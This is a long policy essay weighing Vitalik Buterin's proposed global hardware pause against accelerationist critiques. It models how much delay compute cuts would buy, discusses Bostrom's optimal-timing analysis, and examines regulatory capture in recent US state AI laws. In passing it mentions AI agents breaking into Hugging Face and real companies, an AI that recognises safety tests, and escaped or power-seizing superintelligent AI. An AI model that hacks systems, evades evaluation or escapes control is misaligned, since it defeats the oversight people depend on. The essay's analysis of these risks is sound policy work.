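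Suppose one country has 10% of the world's computing power and ignores the pause, while everyone else complies. If the others cut theirs by 90%, they keep 9% of the original total between them, slightly less than the country that ignored the pause. If they cut by 99%, they keep 0.9%, and that country has about 11 times as much as the rest of the world combined. A deeper cut therefore makes the world safer if everyone joins, but more dangerous if a large country does not. This should worry Buterin a great deal, because he argues that small leads turn into large ones.

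The computing power left outside the scheme must therefore be thinly spread. Laptops are fairly safe to leave out, because their owners would struggle to combine millions of them for a large training run, but it would not be safe to leave out one government with a tenth of the world's AI chips. Hiding that many chips would be difficult, since even a 50-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes, but a government that did not mind being caught could use them openly.

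Armies, which worry Buterin most, are the hardest case because he expects governments to exempt them from any safety rule. The switch makes it hard to exempt an army's existing machines, but a government could order new ones without the trusted chip. He relies on random inspections to catch this. Inspectors would need access to military data centres in rival countries. Governments have sometimes granted similar access for nuclear weapons, usually after long negotiations.

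Others would deal with rivals differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to race for a decisive lead and then, as Buterin puts it, essentially force China to accept a limit on its hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. Dario Amodei has called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026) quotes and disagrees with this statement in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

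Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Unlike Buterin, he would pause before reaching an agreement. This avoids years of waiting for new hardware, but the country that stops first gives up part of its lead for a deal that may never happen.

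### How much time would it buy?

Assume that developers increase the computing power behind their largest training runs fivefold every year, and that a cut shrinks those runs in proportion. The number of years by which the cut sets them back is then

t = ln(1/r) / ln(g)

where r is the share of computing power that remains and g is the yearly growth. With g at 5, a 90% cut returns training runs to their size 1.4 years earlier, and a 99% cut to their size 2.9 years earlier. At fourfold growth, the rate that Epoch AI estimated during the argument over SB 1047, the figures are 1.7 and 3.3 years.

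The assumption about proportion depends on the all-or-none design. Under a legal order, a government might leave a tenth of the world's hardware running and give all of it to one developer. If the largest training run before the pause had used 5% of the total, that developer could then train on twice as much hardware.

AI itself would not go back 1.4 years, because developers would still have their trained models and what they had learned. They would also keep finding better algorithms, which produce the same result with less computing power. If those gains multiply efficiency by a factor of *a* each year, effective computing power after *T* years of pause is *r* × *a*^*T* times its level before the pause.

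| Cut | Length of pause | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | One year | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | Two years | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 99% | One year | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 99% | Two years | 0.09 | 0.36 |

With threefold gains, developers would make up almost all of a 90% cut within two years. With sixfold gains, they would make it up in about 15 months and finish the pause well ahead of where they began. A 99% cut would hold for two years in either case. The difference between 90% and 99% therefore matters more than Buterin's range suggests, and which one the pause achieves depends on how many countries and old machines stay outside the scheme.

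The table probably exaggerates how fast algorithms would improve during a pause, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the AI that now does part of the research runs on the same hardware. If a 90% cut halved the pace of research, two years would bring only one year's usual gains, and developers would still be at 0.3 or 0.6 of their starting point. Nobody knows how large the effect would be. Christiano, as Mowshowitz summarises him, wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready, but a hardware switch would do this only indirectly.

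A cut in computing power would also limit an AI that had already escaped, because the number of copies it can run depends on the available hardware. Buterin thinks that a cut by a factor of 10 to 100 could easily decide whether such an AI wins. A 99% cut would reduce the 100 million superintelligent copies in the *AI 2027* scenario to a million. That would help the defenders, but a million superhuman hackers would still be formidable, particularly if they could break into the laptops that the scheme doesn't cover.

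Much of the time gained could be lost when the pause ends. Buterin does not say whether factories would keep making AI chips during a pause. Suppose the world's stock of AI hardware normally doubles each year while algorithms improve threefold. Effective computing power then grows sixfold a year, and after two years without a pause it would be 36 times its starting level. The next table shows its level on the day a two-year pause ends, and how far AI would then be behind where it would have been without the pause.

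| During the pause | Level at restart | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Factories and research carry on as usual | 36 | None |
| Factories carry on, research runs at half pace | 12 | 7 months |
| Factories stop, research carries on as usual | 9 | 9 months |
| Factories stop, research runs at half pace | 3 | 17 months |

In the first case, the pause delays powerful AI for as long as it lasts, and then all the computing power becomes available at once. After a 90% cut, effective computing power would jump 40-fold, from 0.9 to 36, when the bodies signed again. That could be more dangerous than steady growth, because people would have no chance to learn from the systems in between. The bodies could soften the jump by signing only one week in ten at first and then more often. Chip makers might also cut production if their customers could not use the chips, although customers who expected the pause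 to end would probably keep ordering.

Whether one or two years would be enough depends on the goal. Lifland does not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and he thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment research is almost inseparable from work on making AI more capable, so alignment research may not flourish while that work is paused.

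This doubt applies more strongly to Buterin's plan than to some other pauses. Rodriguez describes a pause in which companies stop building more powerful AI, but people keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and researchers keep studying them. Buterin's switch would turn off most of the hardware those systems run on, so alignment researchers would lose most of their access to the models they need to study.

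Buterin wants the time mainly for defensive technology, and a pause would hardly slow some of that work. Workers can install air filters without AI, for example. But he expects developers of secure software to rely on AI that finds bugs, and vaccine researchers increasingly use AI too. A pause would take away most of these tools just when he wanted everybody to work in wartime mode. The bodies could not exempt the machines running these tools, because the design allows no exceptions, so developers would need to do as much of the AI-dependent work as possible before the pause began.

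## Is delaying advanced AI worth what the delay costs?

If AI would save lives, delaying it means some people die who would otherwise have lived. Andreessen calls deaths of this kind a form of murder. Buterin rejects the accusation but accepts most of the reasoning behind it. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that if biotechnology advances as much in the next 75 years as computers did in the last 75, the results may exceed almost anyone's expectations. He added that ending ageing sounds utopian now, but that putting a chip in nearly every object would also have sounded utopian in 1945. Because he accepts that AI could offer a great deal, he has to show that a few years of delay would do more good than harm.

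Anyone who calls the delay "murder" assumes that it achieves nothing. A regulator who holds back a drug for testing is not a murderer, even though patients die in the meantime, if the tests are likely enough to prevent something worse.

Andreessen's claim also covers all AI, whereas Buterin's exception covers only superintelligence. Under liability rules, hospitals could keep using AI to read scans, and laboratories could keep using it to design drugs. The soft pause is more open to Andreessen's charge because it would stop much of this work.

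### What would a slower civilisation lose?

Verdon told Manifold that the reward people would give up by "killing AI in the womb" is too large to estimate, because AI produces other technologies and can improve both itself and its makers. But if nobody can estimate the reward, its size can't show that the risk is worth taking. An AI catastrophe would also destroy the reward, so a more valuable future means there is more to lose by hurrying as well as by waiting.

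His other argument is that a civilisation has to keep advancing to survive, because its surroundings keep changing and one that stops becomes less fit for them. The threats could be natural disasters, new diseases or rivals that kept advancing.

Natural disasters are a poor reason to hurry the development of advanced AI. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and if nature had a 1-in-10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the odds of surviving that long would be about one in ten trillion. The true yearly risk is almost certainly much lower, so a four-year delay would add very little danger from natural disasters. War and engineered diseases are more serious threats because they are recent and getting worse. Competition from rivals matters if one country slows down alone, but much less if all countries do, and that depends on whether anyone can enforce a pause.

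Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, which Bostrom summarises in the paper discussed below, is a more careful version of the resilience argument. People may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then improve the chances of long-term survival by getting people through this period sooner, even if it adds to the danger at first. D/acc suggests that people could also get through it sooner by paying for protection before everybody is rich.

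On Manifold, Verdon also described a drawback of going too fast, saying that a form of life that changes very quickly loses its connection to what it started as. He did not say how fast is too fast, but anyone who wants to preserve something human has to take that loss seriously. In his debate with Verdon, Buterin offered a choice between two arrival dates for AGI, not between progress and stagnation.

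### Four years or eight?

The published account of Buterin's remark that AGI would be safer in eight years than in four is a short news summary on Coinlive, which passes on a post by the news service PANews. According to the summary, he was not against AGI, and he said a delay of four years would be worthwhile but one of 400 years would be unacceptable. He gave two related reasons:

- Some kinds of progress have to involve people and respect their circumstances, and more computing power cannot speed these up.
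- In American cities, some people build advanced technology while others nearby have no home, which he called "extremely imbalanced acceleration".

The summary gives no figure for how much safer eight years would be, and no answer from Verdon. On Manifold, he replied to people who want to stop by arguing that shutting everything down leads to a bad future, in which those who want power keep the pie small so that they can be the ones to divide it. That argument against stopping has little bearing on whether eight years would be safer than four.

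Buterin's first reason is the better one. Laws, safety tests and public understanding take time to develop, and if AI advances faster than they do, people may hand over power before they know how to limit it. The point about homelessness shows that technology can advance without helping everyone, but four years of delay would not house people unless somebody used the time to house them.

He also doubted that humanity is able to choose the eight-year path. Forecasters disagree about which path it is on. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a podcast in which Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, the world will probably get its eight years without anybody having to slow down or give anything up. If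 Kokotajlo is right, even reaching four years might take a deliberate effort.

### How much safer must a year's delay make AI?

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that AI would end all deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay would then cost the lives of 0.75% of the people now alive, so it would pay for itself only if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. (For someone who starts from a 10% risk, the exact figure is 0.68, because AI could have saved those people only if it went well.)

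Changing the assumptions changes the threshold a great deal:

Δ = (0.75 × d) / (1 + f) + b

Here Δ is the percentage-point reduction in extinction risk that a year's delay must achieve, d is the share of deaths that AI would prevent, f is the number of future people who count for each person now alive, and b is any extinction risk that the delay itself adds.

| Assumption | Reduction needed per year of delay |
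|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| AI would end all deaths, and the next 1,000 years of births count too | 0.044 points |
| AI would end all deaths, and the delay adds 0.5 points of risk | 1.25 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, and the delay adds 0.5 points of risk | 0.575 points |

The third row is based on about 130 million births a year, or 16 future people for each person alive. The second row is probably too high, because it counts every death as an equal loss. If the people AI saved lived another ten years on average, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the threshold would be about 0.02 points.

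A delay could add risk if a less careful country reached superintelligence first, or if computing power jumped when a pause ended. The last two rows show that even a small added risk can outweigh everything else. Half a point of added risk raises the threshold in the second row more than sevenfold.

If AI would end all deaths, waiting eight years instead of four is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of doom by at least about 3 percentage points. To support the delay, someone who starts near Buterin's last stated estimate, slightly under 10%, would have to believe that the extra four years would remove about a third of the risk. Hanson puts the risk below 1%, so on the same assumption he should reject the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the required reduction falls to 0.3 points, and even Hanson might accept the delay. People who agree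 about the risk of doom can therefore disagree about delay because they expect different medical benefits from AI.

The number of deaths each year is the only measured input to an estimate of the lives lost by delaying AI, and the share of those deaths that AI would prevent is a forecast. Medicine has already lengthened lives enormously, which is evidence that it can do more, but nobody has yet stopped human ageing. Clinical trials would also hold up any cures, but even if cures took ten years to arrive after AGI, delaying AGI by a year would still make them arrive a year later.

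The present risk is a judgement. So is the effect of another year's delay on that risk, and this effect matters most to the result. OpenAI tightened its security after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so developers can make some use of extra time, but no one knows how to convert a security improvement into percentage points of extinction risk. The risk that delay adds is also largely a guess, although export records and satellite images can show whether a rival is building data centres. Measurement cannot settle whether future people should count, because that is a question of values.

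### What do the formal models find?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the subject, has examined the question in much more detail. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. The patient might still do well to wait for a better surgeon, as long as the wait is not too long.

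His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more. With x as the chance that AI kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Neither number tells anyone what risk to accept, because "never" is a poor alternative and most people don't value their thousandth year as much as their next one.

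Bostrom therefore later modeled how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. The table gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less each year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
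| The same, and life after AGI is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less to people who have many | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The best wait is shorter when safety work is either very fast or very slow. If the risk falls quickly, people soon get most of the benefit of waiting, and if it hardly falls, they gain little by waiting. Making life after AGI 1,000 or 10,000 times better would not change the results much. Once the reward is large, the results depend mainly on people's chance of living to receive it, which means not dying of ordinary causes before AGI arrives or in a failed launch. This weakens Verdon's argument from an incalculable reward.

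The last row is meant to reflect caution, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. Bostrom takes his figure for how quickly extra years lose value from health economics. But in the simplest model, this adjustment lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%, and very few people would take that gamble for themselves.

### Does Bostrom overstate the cost of a short delay?

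In Bostrom's models, everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. With 8 billion people, that implies 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The totals differ because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, whereas a constant death rate makes many of those deaths happen sooner. For a delay of a few years, the models therefore overstate the number of deaths by a factor of about three.

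The error can reverse the advice. If all years of life count equally, Bostrom's assumptions imply that waiting is worthwhile for as long as the risk is above

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. When the risk falls by 10% a year, k is 0.105. At Bostrom's death rate, the threshold is about 19%, so a person who puts the risk at 10% should want AGI immediately. At the actual rate of 0.75%, the threshold is about 6%, and the same person should wait nearly five years for the risk to fall that far. (The ageing of the people now alive would shorten this slightly.)

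That is close to the four extra years Buterin asked for. But if safety work cut the risk by only 5% a year, the threshold would rise to about 12%, and the best choice would again be to launch at once. For somebody with Buterin's estimate, the best choice depends on whether a year of safety work removes 10% of the risk or 5%, and nobody can currently tell which.

### When should the delay come?

Bostrom would rather go quickly to AGI and pause before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once AGI exists, researchers can study the real system under controlled conditions, rather than only weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. He assumes that safety improves very fast for the first weeks or months after AGI is built, fairly fast for about another year, and slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.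 In one, where AGI would normally take five years, the best plan is to speed up development and launch after 1.3 years.

This gives accelerationists the fast approach they want but adds a pause they don't want. It also challenges Buterin, because eight years spent waiting for AGI would be worth less than a shorter period spent studying it. But the assumption behind it is unproven. An AGI that was built but not deployed could still escape or help its owner seize power, and the pause would come just when competitors had the most to gain by breaking it. The soft pause has the opposite weakness, because researchers could hardly study the system while it lasted.

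A fixed launch date is a poor plan if tests can show how dangerous a system is. In Bostrom's model with safety tests, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He notes that this works only if the people in charge act on the results. They also need tests that an AI cannot recognise as tests, which the testers of OpenAI's Astra did not have.

The number of deaths during a delay also depends on ordinary death rates, which d/acc could lower. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and lose fewer lives than in ten years at today's rates. Buterin's air filters and vaccines would have a much smaller effect, but they would still prevent some deaths during the delay. Bostrom considers a sudden fall in deaths less likely than weaker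 AI making the world more dangerous before AGI arrives, and defences against engineered diseases would also help in that case.

### Whose lives should count?

The best date for AGI differs from person to person. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want it soon, while young and comfortable people can wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many economists do when they judge public policy, makes the best date earlier. Buterin's example of homelessness can therefore support either side. A homeless person might reasonably take a larger risk for a better life than a well-paid engineer would, but only if the benefits of AI would reach homeless people.

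Counting future generations favors delay instead. If only the very long run matters, a year of ordinary deaths matters very little, and a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk of extinction from everything else in that year. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His new paper leaves this perspective for later work. Verdon also cares about the long run, but by his measure much less would be lost if machines replaced humanity.

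A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, predicted that readers would treat a narrow calculation as general support for acceleration. Someone, apparently the author, replied that concern for existing people may be one part of a fuller moral view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but it also means that an accelerationist who cites the result still has to argue for leaving future people out.

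In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent under present circumstances. He is 58 and writes that the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. In Bostrom's models, older people have more to gain from speed, but only if they think the risk is low enough or unlikely to fall, so age alone does not determine whether a person should favor speed.

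An earlier formal model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could easily be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few per cent. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, since they gain nothing from protecting later generations. Better safety techniques might not reduce the danger, because a developer who expected a safer launch could launch sooner.

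## Would liability and compute controls favour large companies and governments?

A rule can make AI safer and still do harm if it leaves a few companies or officials in control of the technology. Accelerationists expect most AI rules to do this, and a respectable economic theory supports their view. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to gain control of their own regulation and use it to keep competitors out. This kind of regulatory capture seldom requires bribery, because officials rely on companies for information, some hope to work in the industry later, and companies study every detail of rules that most of the public never reads.

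Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers welcomed them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied this model to AI, using Prohibition as his example. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could cause a catastrophe. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. Fortune (2023) reports that he repeated the comparison a month later on a podcast his firm sponsors.

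Andreessen also says that anyone who earns a salary or a grant for spreading panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. One of his examples was a Stanford project. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, objected that the researchers already worked at the university and had found many benefits of AI as well as some reasons for concern. Judging people by their financial interests would also disqualify Andreessen, who makes money by investing in AI. Since people on every side have something to gain, it is more useful to ask what a rule would do.

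Andreessen's better argument is that bootleggers can exploit a reform even when the Baptists are right, which does not depend on anyone's motives. Applied to d/acc, the charge is that Buterin's liability rules and soft pause would leave AI in fewer hands than if governments had done nothing, even if he is sincere and right about superintelligence. Andreessen did not make this charge against Buterin, whose first essay on d/acc appeared almost six months later.

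### Who can afford to comply?

Much of the cost of following a rule is the same for every company. Each company has to read the law, write a safety plan, keep records and pay lawyers to check them. If this costs $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 million, but only 0.02% for one that brings in $10 billion. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) calls regulation a moat that protects established companies. McCune, who leads a16z's work with governments, objects that a five-person business should not have to meet standards designed for trillion-dollar companies.

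Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting companies below a certain size. The table shows the same $2 million as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for companies that bring in less than $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $100 million | 2% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

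A company at the $500 million threshold still pays 20 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant, but 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to ruin it. The threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it, though a weak one if the threshold is high enough. A company that makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue needs another $10 million in revenue to cover the $2 million cost. That means growing by 2% if it has just reached $500 million, but doubling in size if the threshold is $10 million.

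A revenue threshold, however, would exempt a well-funded laboratory that built a dangerous system but had nothing to sell. A threshold based on training cost would cover that laboratory. The burden would also be modest, since a $2 million compliance cost is 2% of the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.2% of a $1 billion one. At that scale, the cost of computing power keeps out far more competitors than the cost of compliance. But a training-cost threshold misses capable models that are cheap to train, as Buterin pointed out about SB 1047.

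McCune would regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. That could be worse for small companies. A start-up that sells an AI tool to hospitals would have to follow the rules for medical use, while the much larger company that built the underlying model might have no duties. Governor Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, complaining that it based standards on a model's size without enough regard for whether people used the model in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A rule based on risk will sometimes apply to a very small company. That is a good reason to have such a rule, but McCune does not discuss the burden it would place on the company.

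### Is liability different?

Damages scale roughly with the number of customers, so a company with 1,000 times as many customers as a competitor selling an equally safe product should expect to pay about 1,000 times as much. The cost of going to court, however, is fixed. A company that spends $2 million defending itself against a $1 million claim may be worse off than if it had paid the claim, even if it wins, and a small company cannot afford to do this often.

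Liability is hardest on small companies when the harm is ordinary, but it favours them over large ones when the harm is catastrophic. If an AI system causes $500 million of harm, a company with $10 billion can pay for all of it, whereas a company with $10 million can pay for only 2%. The small company can therefore take risks that would be too expensive for the large one.

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied American industries that exposed workers to dangerous substances. It estimated that companies' efforts to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. If AI companies behaved similarly, they would move their riskiest work into small firms with few assets. That would spread the industry among more companies without making anyone safer or freer. Compulsory insurance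 would stop this, but small firms would find it hard to afford.

Buterin's scheme works against large companies in one important respect, because his "tax" on control would usually make the largest commercial services pay more than an open-source project. But his only protection for small developers is a warning against putting liability everywhere. A court cannot apply a warning, so he would need to turn it into a rule, such as one exempting developers below a certain revenue unless they were reckless.

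He also sees how liability could strengthen governments. If companies fear lawsuits, officials may be able to persuade them to cut off unpopular users without passing a law. He compares this to "debanking", in which banks close the accounts of customers they regard as risky. A large AI company with millions of users would be a convenient partner for a government that wanted to do this.

### What happened in other industries?

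Andreessen's main example is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformers expected to end the problem of banks that were too big to fail. He says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. McCune adds that more than 1,000 small community banks have closed since.

The closures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the number of banks was already falling before the law. According to figures from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the number of insured American banks and savings institutions fell from about 17,900 in 1984 to 7,400 in 2011, or a little over 3% a year, mostly because of mergers. It then fell to about 4,500 by the end of 2024, or a little under 4% a year, so the law may have sped up the decline. Very few new banks opened in the years after 2010, which is better evidence for Andreessen's argument. But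 low interest rates had also made it hard for a new bank to earn money, so it is difficult to say how much the law contributed.

European privacy law is a cleaner test because it took effect on a single day in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, counted the outside technology companies that websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these companies for European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small companies, and market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall increase in concentration had faded by the end of the year, but concentration stayed higher in advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely.

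This supports the accelerationists in a way that calculations of compliance costs do not. The websites were customers choosing which supplier to trust, and a well-known one looked safer. A threshold that exempts small AI developers would not prevent this, because a hospital that fears being sued may still prefer to buy from a company that can pay the damages.

Other research gives the charge less support. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?*, compared American industries by how much federal regulation applied to them. They found that regulation explained little or none of the fall in new firm creation, although Tabarrok is a libertarian economist who would readily have believed the opposite. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the share of their wage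 bill that companies spend on compliance rises with size until they have about 500 employees, then falls. Mid-sized firms bear the heaviest burden because small firms often benefit from exemptions and very large ones from economies of scale.

For AI, this suggests watching the companies just big enough to challenge the leaders. A small-business exemption protects five-person companies, but they are not close to competing with OpenAI. If regulation does entrench the leaders, it will probably do so by slowing down a company with a few hundred employees and one very good model.

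### Do the new state laws protect large companies?

Recent state laws put most of their demands on large developers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires some developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The law's heaviest duties apply to companies that use an enormous amount of computing power to train a model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a $500 million threshold.

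In September 2025, McCune attacked New York's similar RAISE Act as one of several measures that could keep the next generation of builders from starting. The version the legislature had passed by then applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, which already left out nearly every start-up. The state later replaced this test with one based on $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), so nobody can yet measure its effect on competition.

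McCune could reply that small companies often build on models that large ones give away. If a law led a large developer to stop releasing its models, the start-ups that used them would suffer despite being exempt. But having to publish a safety plan and report incidents would give a developer little reason to stop. Liability for what strangers do with a model would give it a much stronger reason, so this reply is a stronger objection to Buterin's scheme than to the state laws.

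Newsom signed two further bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how California will recognise independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not "simply grade its own homework". OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what AI systems can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, opposed the bills. According to Xinhua, the alliance said a separate Californian system would add to the confusion while national and international standards were still developing.

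OpenAI fits the description of a bootlegger, because it is a leading company that wants regulation and can easily afford an audit. The bills fit less well, because neither requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The requirement is on auditors, who must register before they sell audits of compliance with state law. OpenAI's rivals can ignore the arrangement, so it gives OpenAI little protection for now.

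One of the laws might favour large companies because it lets a company use an audit to help reduce its legal liability for harm. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and cuts the damages a company can expect to pay by a fifth. A large company that expects to pay $50 million would save $10 million, so it would buy the audit. A small company that expects to pay $500,000 would save only $100,000, so it would not. Only the large company would benefit, even though the law treats both equally. California could fix this by making audits of small developers simpler or by paying for part of them.

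Auditors could also become captive to the companies they audit, since a company that pays for its own audit can hire someone else if it dislikes the result. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks were selling. AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own earlier work or auditing a company in which they have a financial interest that could affect their judgment. An auditor also cannot assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the matter being audited at the company within the previous 12 months. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

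Large software companies belong to the association that opposed the bills, which also counts against the bootlegger model. Incumbents disagree about which rules they want, but many companies of all sizes would prefer one national standard to a different one in each state. Small companies have the most to gain from a single standard. If ten states each required separate paperwork that cost $2 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $20 million, or 4% of its revenue, instead of 0.4% under one standard.

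### Can the opponents of regulation capture policy too?

Companies can capture policy by blocking rules as well as by writing them. McCune says a16z built its policy and political programme to make sure new companies have a chance to compete. He accuses advocacy groups of taking money from established corporations that want less competition, but he names neither the groups nor the corporations.

a16z's own spending is easier to identify. In August 2025, the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began with more than $100 million. The network later campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

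The alliance between a16z and Brockman is hard to reconcile with the claim that the dispute is between small builders and powerful incumbents. a16z has invested in both OpenAI and start-ups, so it can profit from either. Brockman was spending his own money rather than OpenAI's, but few people are more closely identified with the leading AI company. If state regulation benefited OpenAI so much, he would have little reason to pay for a campaign against it.

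People also move between the firm and the government. Sriram Krishnan, the a16z partner whom Buterin thanked in his first essay, joined the White House in 2025 as a senior adviser on AI policy. Accelerationists usually see a sign of capture when a regulator hires someone from a large company, and they should apply the same standard when a government hires an investor. Such a move does not prove that anyone acted improperly, and a government needs advisers who understand the industry.

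In late September 2026, while Newsom was deciding which of the remaining bills to sign, heads of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favoured self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. OpenAI signed the resulting voluntary accord, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), less than three weeks after asking Congress for mandatory rules. A company can consistently want both, but voluntary rules that the largest companies help to write also give those companies an opportunity for regulatory capture, and no small developers signed the accord.

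Andreessen recognises the danger from big companies. The plan at the end of his essay would let them build AI as fast as they like but would not let them capture regulators or form a government-protected cartel. He does not explain who would stop them from doing this. A government strong enough to keep the biggest companies out of its rule-making would need some of the powers that he fears it would misuse.

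### Who would gain from control over computing power?

In an essay for a16z, Andreessen argues that AI cannot be contained like plutonium because it consists of mathematics and code. He writes that stopping it would require a world government to monitor every computer and send "jackbooted thugs" to seize graphics chips. That would be true of a ban on all AI, but Buterin's soft pause covers only industrial hardware. This hardware fills large buildings, uses a great deal of electricity and comes from a handful of manufacturers, so governments could control it without inspecting personal computers.

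Another of Andreessen's arguments is harder to answer. He says the fight over social media taught him that a slippery slope is "an inevitability". In his account, platforms agreed to remove a few kinds of terrible content, and then officials and activists kept demanding that they remove more. By the same reasoning, a government that can switch off computing power in an emergency will treat more and more situations as emergencies.

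In a mild example from California, Newsom ordered officials on 18 September 2026 to carry out the auditing laws faster, nine days after signing them. According to Mondaq, the order also contemplated stationing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and advancing an AI "kill switch" that the government could verify. An accelerationist could fairly say that California started down a slippery slope within nine days. But the order came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies, and governments ought to respond to new evidence. One would have to see whether officials loosen the rules when the danger falls to tell a slippery slope from a sensible response.

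Exemptions are a more likely route to concentrated power than the switch itself. Buterin expects any safety law to exempt the government's own army and companies that work closely with it. Large AI companies are the best placed to win military contracts, so an exemption would let them keep working while their competitors had to stop. He makes the pause all-or-nothing to prevent this. If that part of the design failed, the soft pause would concentrate power almost exactly as its critics fear.

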